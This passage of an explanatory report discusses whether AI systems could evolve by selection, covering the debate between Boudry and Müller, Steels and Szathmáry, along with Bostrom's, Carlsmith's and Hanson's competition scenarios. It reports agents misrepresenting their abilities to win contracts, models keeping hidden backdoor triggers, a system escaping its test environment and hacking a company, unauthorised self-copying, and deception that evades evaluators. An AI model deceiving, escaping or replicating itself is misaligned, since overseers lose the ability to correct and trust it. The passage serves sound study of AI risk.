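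Tierra supports Hendrycks's third premise for open competition. Parasitism evolved there even though nobody rewarded it and the programs had no goals or understanding of one another. Tierra also shows a limit to selfishness, because a parasite surrounded only by other parasites has no copying routine to use. But Tierra contained no people, so a program could not spread by being useful to them. AI systems now spread mainly by being useful, so the experiment cannot show how selection in a market would turn out.

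The newsletter contrasts the parasites in Tierra with the results of GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving it. When GenProg had to fix a sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order, so a version that returned an empty list passed. A human had set GenProg's fitness criterion and it didn't match the goal, whereas Tierra had no such criterion. Breeding and open competition can both produce traits that nobody wants, but better tests would help only with breeding.

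### What domestication changes

The table places dog breeding, Tierra and present AI development on five of the dimensions.

| Dimension | Dog breeding | Tierra | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with rare random errors | Accurate, with random errors | Exact, so changes come from training and editing |
| Size of changes | Small | Small | Anything from a small edit to a complete redesign |
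| Where traits come from | Two parents | Mostly one parent | Many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| What success depends on | Breeders' wishes | Speed of copying, resistance to parasites | Test results, cost, developers' and customers' choices |
| Who controls reproduction | People | Nobody | Mostly companies and users |

The argument depends mostly on the last row. Boudry, writing for Human Progress, defines domestication as human control over reproduction. Dogs became friendly because breeders put down those that attacked people, or at least did not let them breed. Pit bulls and rottweilers are partial exceptions because some breeders wanted aggression towards other animals. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam freely and choose their own mates.

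Dogs were under strong selection and must have competed intensely for a place by the fire, but the winners were docile. The third premise is therefore false as a general claim. Selection favours whatever spreads in a given environment, and in some environments that is obedience. The genes for docility can still be called selfish, because docile dogs leave more puppies. Boudry and Friederich accept this usage but point out that it doesn't support any conclusion about selfish or domineering individuals. Hendrycks's argument also needs the premise that the people and markets that choose among AI systems will reward traits that harm people.

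Boudry and Friederich think competition between firms need not have this effect, and they compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy. Aircraft makers compete fiercely, but none gains customers by selling unsafe planes. The comparison works best for harms that customers notice and suffer themselves. A factory may pollute a river without losing customers, and customers may even prefer an AI agent that cheats third parties on their behalf.

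The experiments so far suggest that markets can either favour or discourage selfish behaviour. In the token market, agents that gave short and mostly wrong answers took over because nobody paid for correct ones. Pilgrim and colleagues observe that this resembles the selfish behaviour Hendrycks describes, though no agent was pursuing its own interest. They add that bad answers are less likely to be profitable in fields where customers check the work. They also cite a 2026 study by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions between rounds. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. Those agents changed individually and did not replace one another, so the study shows that deception can be profitable, which is necessary but not sufficient for selection to favour it.

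Selection can also favour a mixture of good and bad behaviour. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models lineages of AI systems that inherit a probability of acting as humans want and otherwise act for themselves. All copies face the same shocks, but each acts independently. The two-action model of Lo and Zhao shows why a lineage might hedge. Suppose that only well-behaved copies leave offspring in nine generations out of ten, and only badly behaved ones do in the other, perhaps because oversight has broken down. The fastest-growing lineage behaves well 90% of the time, and it outgrows one that behaves well 99% of the time by about 16% a generation on average. An overseer could then see mostly good behaviour for a long time, even if it never became universal.

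That example is extreme, because real systems seldom lose all their descendants through one wrong choice. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* acknowledges that real copies might coordinate instead of acting independently, and that the organisations that build and deploy AI would influence the selection. The paper defines alignment by behaviour and that behaviour's effects on reproduction, so it does not show what goals such systems would have.

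Whether selection is strong, as the second premise claims, depends on what opposes it. The example of types A and B showed that small changes in transmission can offset selection, and developers make such changes whenever they find and retrain selfish agents. Hendrycks replies that competition also reduces this correction. A company whose agents have worked for months without a serious mistake will be tempted to save money by checking them less, and a company that keeps checking may lose business to one that doesn't.

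### Selecting for intelligence

*Evolvable AI*, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, makes a different case for alarm, without claiming that AI systems already evolve as wild animals do. It distinguishes breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios, much as Boudry and Friederich distinguish domesticated from feral evolution. But the three researchers doubt that breeders can stay in control.

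The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, explains the main reason in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Farmers have bred animals for traits, such as milk yield, that do not affect who controls the animals' reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which allowed humans to control animals. An AI system with more of this ability may be better at deceiving and escaping its overseers, even if nobody selects for that.

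Boudry answers that greater ability does not bring a desire to escape. After decades of improvement, chess computers play far better than any human, but they are as easy to switch off as ever. On this view, a drive for self-preservation or dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs refute the idea that skill always weakens control, but they are a poor guide to general agents because they can only choose moves. An agent that writes software, sends messages and spends money has many more ways to affect whether people keep it running. The link that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose is therefore plausible for such agents, but they support it with an analogy too, and neither analogy shows how strong the link is.

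The institute also points out that an organism can manipulate another without being intelligent. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. AI systems could likewise become dangerous well before they match humans, but the virus acquired its abilities through a long history of blind selection, which no AI system has had.

### Deception, goals and tests

Boudry's commentary on *Evolvable AI*, titled *Domesticated, not feral*, appeared in PNAS in July 2026 with a reply from the three researchers. Much of the exchange concerns deception. *Evolvable AI* had argued that language models already deceive, and that some keep hidden triggers for bad behaviour after ordinary safety training. Boudry attributes the apparent deception to imitation. Language models learn from human writing, so a model in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI might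 say, just as it will declare its love in a romance. For deception to be Darwinian, deceptive models would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on. Boudry thinks the opposite is happening, because laboratories retrain models that behave badly.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that the origin of deception matters less than its effects. A deceptive agent can gain influence over people whether evolution or training made it deceptive, and it might use that influence to acquire the ability to reproduce with heritable variation. Open competition could then begin among systems that had never been subject to it.

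Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that AI systems have nothing to gain from deception. A moth whose wings imitate a predator's eyes has no idea what it is doing, but its genes become more or less common depending on whether the trick works. A language model's deceptions have no comparable effect on its own future. Boudry also distinguishes the goals of evolved animals, which are persistent drives they carry into every situation, from the goals of AI systems, which are narrow targets people give them for one task. Many of these systems are loose collections of models that start up for a single job and then disappear.

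Both points fit some systems better than others. In a market where companies keep the agents that win contracts, an agent's lies can affect whether it gets copied, as Ying's experiment suggests. Readers of Boudry's essay objected that agents now pursue goals for longer and longer. One cited an incident in which a system running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. The incident shows that a system can act against its overseers' wishes without any evolved drive. It is not evidence of evolution, because nothing suggests that variants competed and passed on their traits.

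Boudry claims that laboratories select against deception, but they can do so only when they detect it. As in Harris's model, a system that hides its faults better may pass where a more honest one fails. Müller and colleagues make the more general point that as AI systems become more complex, evaluators will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, as breeders judge animals, and such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. In ordinary use, at ten million tasks a day, the same model would fail about ten times a day.

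Boudry grants that evaluators will see only behaviour and that this carries some risk, but replies that the same was true of all breeding until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. An occasional mistake in dog breeding did limited harm, though, because one vicious dog could bite only the people near it. Millions of copies of a model share the same weights, so a rare fault in the weights is present in every copy.

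### Many breeders or an ecosystem

A single company that trains, tests and sells its own model is clearly a breeder. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are harder to classify. *Evolvable AI* treats them as closer to an ecosystem. They are easy to copy, and users, hobbyists and competing firms all influence which versions multiply. Even if the developer selected for docility, later selection can undo that domestication. For example, a social media platform picks the version that keeps people scrolling, and a criminal picks the one that is best at attacking computers.

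Boudry sees these simply as many breeders. Medieval wheat varieties and dog breeds came from countless separate and often unconscious choices by people who wanted different things, without a central programme. A criminal's attack tool is dangerous because a criminal wanted it to be, much as cigarettes are addictive because tobacco companies designed them that way. Boudry adds that varied preferences make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type, just as dogs have developed in many directions.

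Whether diversity protects people depends on what the selectors have in common. Suppose there are a thousand groups of users, each preferring agents suited to its own work. If half the groups copy persuasive agents 1% more often than other agents and half copy them 1% less often, persuasive agents take over in some groups and disappear in the rest, a pattern like that of dog breeds. But if persuasion makes every group 1% more likely to copy an agent, a persuasive type grows from one in a thousand agents in each group to half of them after about 694 rounds. The groups' other preferences don't slow this down unless they happen to work against persuasive agents.

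Low cost and an ability to please are obvious candidates for such a shared preference. Pilgrim and colleagues note that most real AI systems have a charge or limit on the tokens they use, and that training for human approval can produce flattery at the expense of accuracy. Many independent breeders could therefore push AI in the same harmful direction even if none of them wanted that result.

So Boudry is right about the classification as long as each copy depends on a human decision. A user who downloads a flattering assistant is choosing it, even if unwisely. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are right that such choices give little assurance that the machines will be docile. With so many people choosing, nobody can change what all of them reward, whereas a single breeder could change the criteria overnight. The population becomes an ecosystem in the full sense when variants can spread without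 anyone choosing them.

### If some systems escaped

Domesticated animals sometimes return to living on their own. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of such cases, notes that domestication can leave animals and plants poorly equipped for the wild, but that many have established themselves there anyway. An escaped AI system would have a comparable handicap if it depended on scarce hardware and paid accounts, but it would have the advantage of being able to borrow code. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks compares such borrowing to how bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance by taking up genes from unrelated species.

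Borrowed code and deliberate design move a population away from the paradigm of natural selection, and Boudry and Friederich think this makes selfishness less likely to evolve by itself. But if the systems already reproduce without human permission, design and borrowing could help them become better at it much faster than random mutation would. This complicates the use of Darwinian spaces as a guide to danger, because foresight in design is reassuring only if the designing agent has good goals.

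Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably end up reproducing in the wild, by accident or because someone releases them, and that they would be very hard to stamp out, since imperfect attempts would favour the systems best at evading them. But Boudry expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. The contest between computer viruses and antivirus software has gone on for decades without a final victory, parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and obedient AI systems would help to hunt down feral ones.

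The parasite comparison assumes that the feral systems would still need people. Tierra's parasites needed their hosts' copying routines, and computer viruses need computers that people maintain. Machines that could run their own power stations and chip factories would compete with people for the same resources, and competitors can drive one another extinct. Boudry mentions one such case, the large mammals that humans wiped out in the late Pleistocene, but sets it aside because those animals faced a uniquely intelligent species and had no intelligent allies. Domesticated AI would put people in a better position, but how much better depends on whether those systems stayed loyal, which is the question in dispute.

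### What would settle the disagreement

Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation in tests. They think this makes a transition to open competition possible, though they do not present the copying as a product of evolution. That transition would also require the copies to differ in heritable ways that affect how well they spread.

Rana and Singh propose checking a system for the complete loop. An assessor would ask whether it can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next, whether it can vary them, whether anything rewards some variants over others, and whether it can access the outside world through browsers, cloud computing or robots. They cite Continual Harness, an agent that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs. It shows persistence and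 variation, but it is a single agent changing over time, not yet a population.

Rana and Singh would also require developers to record the descent of models, prompts and memories, and to forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves unsupervised. Their proposal has no numerical cut-offs, so an assessor would still have to judge how much variation or independence is too much. But it replaces a dispute about what counts as breeding with questions engineers can answer about a particular system.

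The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone affordable measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harm of going without a technology, and cites the deaths from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. But Boudry would accept a narrower rule for irreversible catastrophes, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

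Both sides therefore accept that blind evolution among capable machines would be dangerous and that human control over copying is the main safeguard. Boudry believes this control is still nearly complete and that current methods do little to weaken it, while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry believe present research is gradually weakening it. The three researchers consider the Darwin Gödel Machine a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry considers it breeding because humans wrote its benchmarks. The factual question between them is how close AI systems are to producing altered copies of themselves that survive and multiply without anyone deciding to keep them.

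## Whether competition removes values that do not help an agent spread

If altered copies begin to multiply without anyone deciding to keep them, they might gradually drop every activity that takes time and earns nothing, even if none of them ever harms a person. In the growth example, type B composes music it doesn't sell, and this habit alone leaves it outnumbered a thousand to one. Would friendship, play and consciousness disappear in the same way?

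### Two thought experiments

Bostrom imagines a society of uploads, which are working simulations of particular people's brains, made from detailed scans. Engineers learn to isolate parts of these minds and connect them to parts of others. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so minds become more standardised. An upload first rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts instead of knowing arithmetic, then a language module to phrase its thoughts, and finally an executive module to run its life. Uploads that still do these things for themselves may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. The result could be a rich and very complex economy in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom considers this a catastrophe because nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth, though he does not mind if machines replace biological humans.

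This scenario may not happen if a language module works well only with arithmetic and executive modules built to match it, because the most efficient bundle might then be something like a whole human mind. Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect this. The human bundle evolved in brains that could not copy their modules or exchange signals at high speed, and without those limits a different arrangement may work better.

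In the other thought experiment, the workers remain conscious but only work, because the fittest way of life turns out to be ceaseless, repetitive labour aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Agents that stop to joke, dance or fall in love produce less and become rarer. Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and such pursuits "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for a flourishing life. Type B is eudaemonic if it is conscious and composes for the sake of the music.

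### Why present leisure is weak evidence

Bostrom argues that competition could still eliminate pursuits such as art and holidays, although they have survived it so far. He describes the present mismatch between human desires and reproductive success as an evolutionary disequilibrium, which need not last. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, people would probably evolve a direct desire for offspring or an instinctive dislike of birth control. A culture that promoted large families might take over even sooner.

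Average incomes have risen for two centuries because economies grew faster than populations. That was possible only because people want few children and take years to raise them. Neither limit would apply to uploads. If a government guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let it copy itself freely, a thousand claimants doubling daily would become a billion in 20 days. Without limits on copying, the population would grow until the average income barely covered the cost of running an upload, leaving nothing to spend on activities such as music.

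The disequilibrium does not explain everything, since people already danced and told jokes in the Pleistocene. Biologists often explain such behaviour as a display that uses a lot of resources. Only a healthy peacock can support an enormous tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of health. Perhaps machines would write poetry to show their spare capacity.

Bostrom doubts that this would preserve much. A lot of display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without mates. Machines could also prove their qualities using fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them, much as banks already trust account statements more than expensive watches. And some displays have no value in themselves, such as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for status by destroying their own wealth in public.

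### Extinction or a shrinking share

An agent can be outcompeted in two senses. It may lose its resources to rivals until it dies out, or it may survive, perhaps with no drop in numbers, while its share of the population and of total wealth keeps falling.

The outcome of the growth example depends on whether there is room to expand. While there is, the number of Bs grows by 9% a period even as the As overtake them, so the amount of music keeps increasing. On fixed hardware, each new A replaces a B. If a million machines start out split equally between the two types, about one B is left after 1,513 periods.

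Bostrom considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because the As would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. How bad it is depends on the comparison. A galaxy with a thousandth of its resources devoted to music may contain far more music than Earth does now, but only a thousandth of what it could have contained.

### The patience argument

Both thought experiments assume that eudaemonic agents keep spending resources on what they value while they compete. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2013 post, which Tomasik quotes, that they need not. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reasons to survive, gather resources and defend itself as one that wants to fill it with copies of itself. Kindness was a handicap in the past because most animals act on short-term drives. Those inclined to help others did so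 at once, while their rivals accumulated power. An agent that plans ahead can accumulate power now and help later. On this view, selection favours patience rather than selfishness, just as investors who reinvest their returns end up richer than those who spend them.

The argument has several premises. The agent must care about the distant future and be able to hold back until then. The agent and its successors must keep its values in the meantime. Those values must not make it any worse at gathering resources. Finally, a time must come when it can safely start spending those resources.

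Suppose type B meets these conditions and postpones all its music. It then grows by 10% a period, like A, so there is always one A for every 1,000 Bs. If B had kept composing, A would have caught up with it by period 756. By postponing, B has about a thousand times the resources it would otherwise have had by then. If it then spent them all on music, it could compose about 9,000 times as much as it would have composed over the whole 756 periods without postponing.

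These figures assume unlimited room to grow. When the hardware runs out, B's future depends on whether it can keep its machines. If they are secure, B can compose for as long as they last. If A can still take them by being more productive, the ratio of Bs to As halves every 76 periods once B starts composing, so B must keep waiting. A population that postpones its music forever would be hard to distinguish from one with no interest in music, and it would work ceaselessly, as in Bostrom's thought experiment. Bostrom mentions that some eudaemonic agents might survive only by permanently suppressing their inclinations.

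Carl Shulman made a similar argument about space colonisation in 2012, as Tomasik notes. Waiting might be only a slight disadvantage there. A self-replicating probe would need only a few extra instructions to race outwards like its rivals and build something worthwhile once there was nowhere left to go. If those instructions slowed it by one part in a billion, it would finish a journey of ten billion light years about ten years late. The race would also end, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

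Patience could also be a reply to the outsourcing scenario. In a July 2025 talk titled *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values aim at. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, but the parents' values direct it. Unconscious modules could likewise do all the work for owners who wanted conscious lives to exist. But the owners' goal would have to keep directing the modules, which is doubtful in Bostrom's version, where uploads rent even the module that makes their decisions.

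### Who else is patient

Tomasik accepts that patience could keep altruism from disappearing but expects it to remain a minority value. Companies and wealthy people already plan strategically, and it is unclear how caring about events a million years away would help anyone displace them. If they expect artificial intelligence to determine the future, they can invest in it too. Egoists may also become patient, because someone who expects to live for billions of years has selfish reasons to care about the distant future.

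The patience argument therefore gives no reason to expect altruists to gain on equally patient egoists, since everyone who waits keeps the share of resources they started with. People who act kindly on impulse do worse because they spend at once. Tomasik thinks that much of today's altruism comes from such emotional impulses and that competition could remove it.

Tomasik also points out that values change without any selection. Few present differences in values affect how many children people have, though Catholicism, which prohibits birth control, and the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade procreation, are exceptions. Yet moral views shift considerably from one century to the next, and patience cannot protect a value if its holders gradually stop caring about it.

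### Rivals whose strategy cannot be copied

The strategy-stealing assumption, a term Carlsmith takes from Christiano, is that an agent's values make no difference to how well it gathers resources. For example, a utilitarian competing with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips can copy everything its rival does until the end, then make happy people instead of paperclips.

Two such agents might still waste most of their resources on an arms race, but Carlsmith treats this as a separate and easier problem. Both would prefer smaller arsenals, so both gain if they can make binding promises to disarm.

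No such bargain is possible with what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values. A locust wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and has no further use for them. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. It values the burning itself, so it would not agree to stop, whereas a paperclip maker would agree because it wants the matter for paperclips.

Suppose a locust type grows by 11% a period because it destroys nine tenths of the useful matter wherever it settles. If the patient B doesn't do the same, the ratio of Bs to locusts halves about every 77 periods. If B copies the locusts, it keeps its share of the territory but has only a tenth as much matter left for music. Waiting longer doesn't help B in either case.

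Carlsmith lists other disadvantages that good values might bring. An agent with good values may refuse to lie or steal, and it may have frail humans to protect. The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or tyranny that the agent wants to prevent. The agent may spend time checking that its successors share its values, while a rival that doesn't care what its successors want can skip the checks. A commenter on the talk added that agents that stop to reflect would be at a disadvantage in a race to launch space probes.

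Carlsmith admits that the locust example is something of a cheat, because it picks the worst rival out of all possible value systems, and actual competition may never produce it. Competitive strength also has no single ranking, since it depends on the environment. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. Still, competition could gradually push values towards those of the locusts, because an agent that starts to value power for its own sake may gain a slight advantage over one that treats it only as a means.

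Much depends on whether attack or defence is easier in space. If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, a patient agent can hold its territory against locusts with a small part of its resources and use the rest as it likes. Carlsmith often meets people who are confident that defence has this advantage, but he does not share their confidence. The same commenter put the probability that it does at about 80%, and estimated that letting locusts compete freely would therefore lose about 20% of the future's expected value.

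A world of locusts might not be entirely worthless. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty. He suggests that people might react to such a world as they now do to wild nature, in which some see mostly splendour and others mostly suffering.

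### Why a free market may not be enough

Bostrom gives three reasons why the market might fail to protect eudaemonic lives. The argument for relying on the market is that people who value such lives could pay for them. Governments today, similarly, see no need to subsidise consumption to stop investment from crowding it out.

Property may be insecure, since more efficient agents could seize the wealth of eudaemonic ones in a coup or obtain laws that favour themselves. Eudaemonic agents might steal too, but because they are less productive, they would probably lose more than they gained. Bostrom thinks they would not necessarily lose a war, because the two types would be unlikely to form two opposing camps. Several coalitions might compete for members. If advanced minds could commit themselves permanently and prove it, eudaemonic agents that joined the winning side could be safe from then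 on.

Values may also change from one generation to the next. If one in 1,000 of the patient B's successors loses interest in music each period, and no A acquires it, B's share of the population halves every 693 periods even though B grows as fast as A. To prevent this, either B has to copy its values almost perfectly or an equal number of As have to acquire an interest in music.

The remaining problem is free riding. Suppose a million people want eudaemonic lives to continue, and each dollar given to a fund for this purpose is worth a thousandth of a cent to each of them. The dollar produces ten dollars of benefit in total, but the giver gets back only a thousandth of a cent. Everyone would be better off if all contributed, yet each person does better by keeping the money. An agent whose only aim was to create as many such lives as possible would not be tempted to keep it, because, unlike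 most people, it would have nothing better to spend it on.

### The colonisation frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) modelled a wave of colonists spreading through unowned territory, where property is least secure. The colonists move between "oases", such as stars, that are separated by nearly empty space. Each colony grows for a time and then launches seeds towards new oases. The model assumes that an oasis belongs to whoever arrives first, that colonists' values vary and colonies act independently, and that the race has lasted long enough for selection to take effect.

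If a colony launches N seeds and on average one in A survives the journey to an empty oasis, it founds G = N/A new colonies. If G is greater than 1 at the front, some colonists could launch a little sooner or aim a little further, accept heavier losses, and still have enough surviving offspring to pull ahead of everyone else. This continues until the front moves at the highest speed at which G equals 1, where a colony that launches a million seeds loses 999,999 of them on average.

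Selection also very strongly favours tougher seeds. Suppose that the risk of destruction is constant along the way and that only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives the whole trip. One in a million would then survive half of it. A seed that can penetrate twice as far would have that same one-in-a-million chance over the whole trip, so a million of these would produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion ordinary seeds.

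Colonies at the front can spare nothing for music, because a colony that spends resources on anything but speed loses its place there. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

Shulman's patient probes could pass this test, since they behave just like the others until they stop. Deciding when to stop is difficult. Hanson (2008) argues in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that colonists who fall behind through bad luck might catch up through good luck, so intense competition favours those who keep trying. A patient colonist could therefore relax only when it had almost no chance of returning to the front.

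Two features of the model favour the patient colonist at that stage. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take, though long-range weapons might still destroy it. Most of the colonised volume ends up far behind the front, where the first wave may have left starlight and other resources that couldn't support rapid growth. Hanson notes that a slower wave with different values might use them. If both waves start from the same place and the second moves at 79% of the first one's speed, it reaches about half as much volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49).

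The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, points out that colonists in Hanson's model travel in short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Probes that crossed most of the distance in one journey would go through few generations. If locusts gain 1% a generation on everyone else, their relative numbers rise by about 10% in ten generations but about 21,000-fold in a thousand.

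Hanson is cautious about the forecast, giving at least a 5% chance that its assumptions fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants. Hanson also thinks the colonists could find value and happiness while living close to subsistence, as most people in history did. Anyone who wanted to prevent the race would have to act early. While the economy near Earth is still growing fast, richer and better-equipped fleets can overtake colonists who break the rules. Once growth there slows, the fastest colonists will be out of reach.

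### Can competition create recognisable values?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes the assumption, made so far, that kindness and play are burdens an agent must either bear or postpone. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of a talk from December 2025, he argues that fierce competition produced human values. Affection helps animals find allies, curiosity helps them learn, and anger makes them punish cheats. Groups whose members cooperate defeat groups whose members don't, so groups develop norms such as honour and justice to keep cooperation going.

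Competition need not make everyone alike either. Plankton compete intensely in an almost uniform ocean, yet there are many kinds. Millidge explains this partly by frequency-dependent selection, in which a type loses its advantage as it becomes common because others evolve to counter or exploit it. The example of A and B left this out. If A's growth fell steadily from 10% when it was rare to 8% when it was universal, while B's stayed at 9%, each would settle at half the population. This would preserve diversity, but not necessarily music, because whatever keeps A in check might be another kind of tireless worker.

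Millidge thinks human-like values can evolve only if many agents have roughly equal power and gain from dealing with one another. The agents must communicate well, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. They must also be unable to work out the best action from scratch each time. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't calculate exactly when stealing would benefit them.

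Some of these conditions already hold for groups of AI agents, such as those in the donor game, which could see one another's records. But Millidge lists several ways advanced machines could break the conditions. One machine might become stronger than all the others combined. They might read one another's minds so well that nobody could cheat, and so no longer need the values that guard against cheating. They might merge, or pursue such narrow goals that they had little to trade. Or they might have enough computing power to calculate the best time to betray an ally instead of following rules.

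Several readers thought the argument confused cooperation with the values people care about. In the comments on *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), one distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from treating friendship as a useful policy. People drop useful policies as soon as they stop working, just as someone who puts on high heels immediately changes how they have always walked. Machines that cooperated only because it was useful would abandon their allies just as quickly. Another reader observed that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only corporations would be dead.

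Cooperation may also fail to protect weaker agents. One commenter pointed out that human cooperation developed mostly among people of similar power, and humans have treated weaker animals much worse. Tomasik expects powerful agents to keep helping one another but is unsure whether compassion for the powerless would survive.

Millidge conceded much of this in reply. Competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but does not do so systematically. Cooperation may be a common outcome, but it need not include humans or rest on anything they would recognise as moral values. Bostrom's scenarios are compatible with this, since the outsourcing modules in them cooperate extremely well.

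### When each side is right

Bostrom's pessimism is justified if agents go on competing for the same resources indefinitely and attack takes fewer resources than defence. Competition will then eliminate any value that puts an agent at even a very small disadvantage, given enough generations. His pessimism is also justified if the quickest way to gather resources destroys most of what they could have been used for, or if agents cannot preserve their values while they wait.

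Christiano and Shulman are right if agents plan far ahead, pass on their values reliably, and eventually hold resources that nobody can take from them. In that case, competition removes impatience but leaves other values roughly as common as they were among the agents when competition began, so values that few powerful agents held at the start will remain rare.

Millidge is right about cases where many agents of similar strength deal with one another repeatedly and have to rely on rules. People would benefit only if the machines considered them worth cooperating with, which becomes less likely as the gap in ability grows.

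Some of these conditions depend on physics and engineering, such as how many resources it takes to defend a star or how accurately a mind can copy its goals. Others depend on institutions. Patient agents can start spending sooner if someone enforces their property rights, and can avoid a destructive race for unclaimed territory if someone divides it up beforehand.

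## Whether only a singleton could control evolution

Governments enforce property rights and allocate land within their own borders, but nobody does so for the whole world, let alone for other stars. Bostrom argues that local rules would not be enough to protect music and friendship, because a power that protected them only at home would lose ground to powers that did not protect them. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

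### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single agency at the highest level, which can prevent every threat to its supremacy and control matters such as taxation and territory.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a machine so capable that nobody could thwart its plans. Even a moral code might be enough. If a code tells its followers to favour one another, then once enough people follow it and can check who else does, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. Bostrom would call this a singleton if the code were detailed enough to make world society act in a coordinated way. He would say the same of a world in which all advanced cultures had independently arrived at the same basic values.

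A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. A company that had driven out all its competitors would not be one either if a state could still break it up. Several singletons could exist in the universe at once, provided they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

A singleton need not manage everything. Its inhabitants could pursue very different goals, as people do in a liberal democracy, and elected representatives could make its decisions. If it were a machine, people might hardly notice it, because it could limit itself to a few tasks such as guaranteeing security. It might also run evolutionary algorithms to increase the diversity of its population. Whatever its form, a singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all acted together but each does better by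 acting alone.

### The argument from rival powers

Bostrom does not claim to know that unmanaged evolution would lead to unconscious modules or ceaseless work, as in his two thought experiments. His argument is about what it would take to prevent such outcomes if they were the default:

1. Steering evolution towards eudaemonic agents makes a power less productive than it could be.
2. A less productive power loses ground to rivals that care only about productivity.
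3. In the long run it becomes marginal, dies out or gives up its policy, so selection among powers undoes whatever it achieved at home.
4. Only an agency without rivals can escape this, so only a singleton can control evolution in the long run.

Steering evolution puts a power at a competitive disadvantage almost by definition. If protecting composers, for example, made a power more productive, competition would spread the policy without any steering.

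The types A and B from earlier show how selection can return at a higher level. Take two powers of equal size, North and South, each with as many As as Bs. In South, the As grow by 10% a period and the Bs by 9%. North taxes its As and spends the money on concerts, so its As grow by only 8% while its Bs still grow by 9%. After 300 periods, 94% of North's machines are Bs, so the policy has worked within North. But North now has only 6% of the world's machines, and the Bs' share of all machines has fallen from 50% to 11%.

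Bostrom adds that the long run could arrive soon if minds can copy themselves quickly. If rival powers doubled their economies every month and one power gave up a tenth of its growth rate, its economy would halve relative to theirs every ten months.

A power that expects to lose ground may cut back its eudaemonic activities before any rival overtakes it. North's rulers, for example, could read the forecast above and cancel the concerts in the first period. Bostrom points out that such anticipation could bring about at once what evolution would otherwise take a long time to produce. A mistaken belief could also start the process, since a power that wrongly thinks its neighbours have abandoned all leisure may abandon its own, and the neighbours may then do the same in response.

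The weakest step is the inference that a population whose share is falling will become marginal or extinct. In the example, North's share falls, but its population keeps growing as long as there is room. North is in danger only if South can use its greater size to gain control of North's resources.

Countries today also keep many policies that make them less competitive. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear energy more than fossil fuels, although nuclear is generally safer and they could probably grow faster by relaxing the rules. Assadi gives two reasons why countries may not stay free to keep such policies. Population growth may eventually use up the surplus income that pays for them, as Bostrom also argues. Technology also now changes too fast for the most competitive institutions to spread before conditions change again, but selection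 would have time to spread them if progress slowed or stopped.

### Coordination without a ruler

Assadi asks a slightly broader question than Bostrom. Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, whether or not the result is bad. The historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per area of land, so farming societies tended to win fights over territory, and hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

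Assadi thinks a world government could, in principle, prevent such a future, but so could strong coordination among many powers or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

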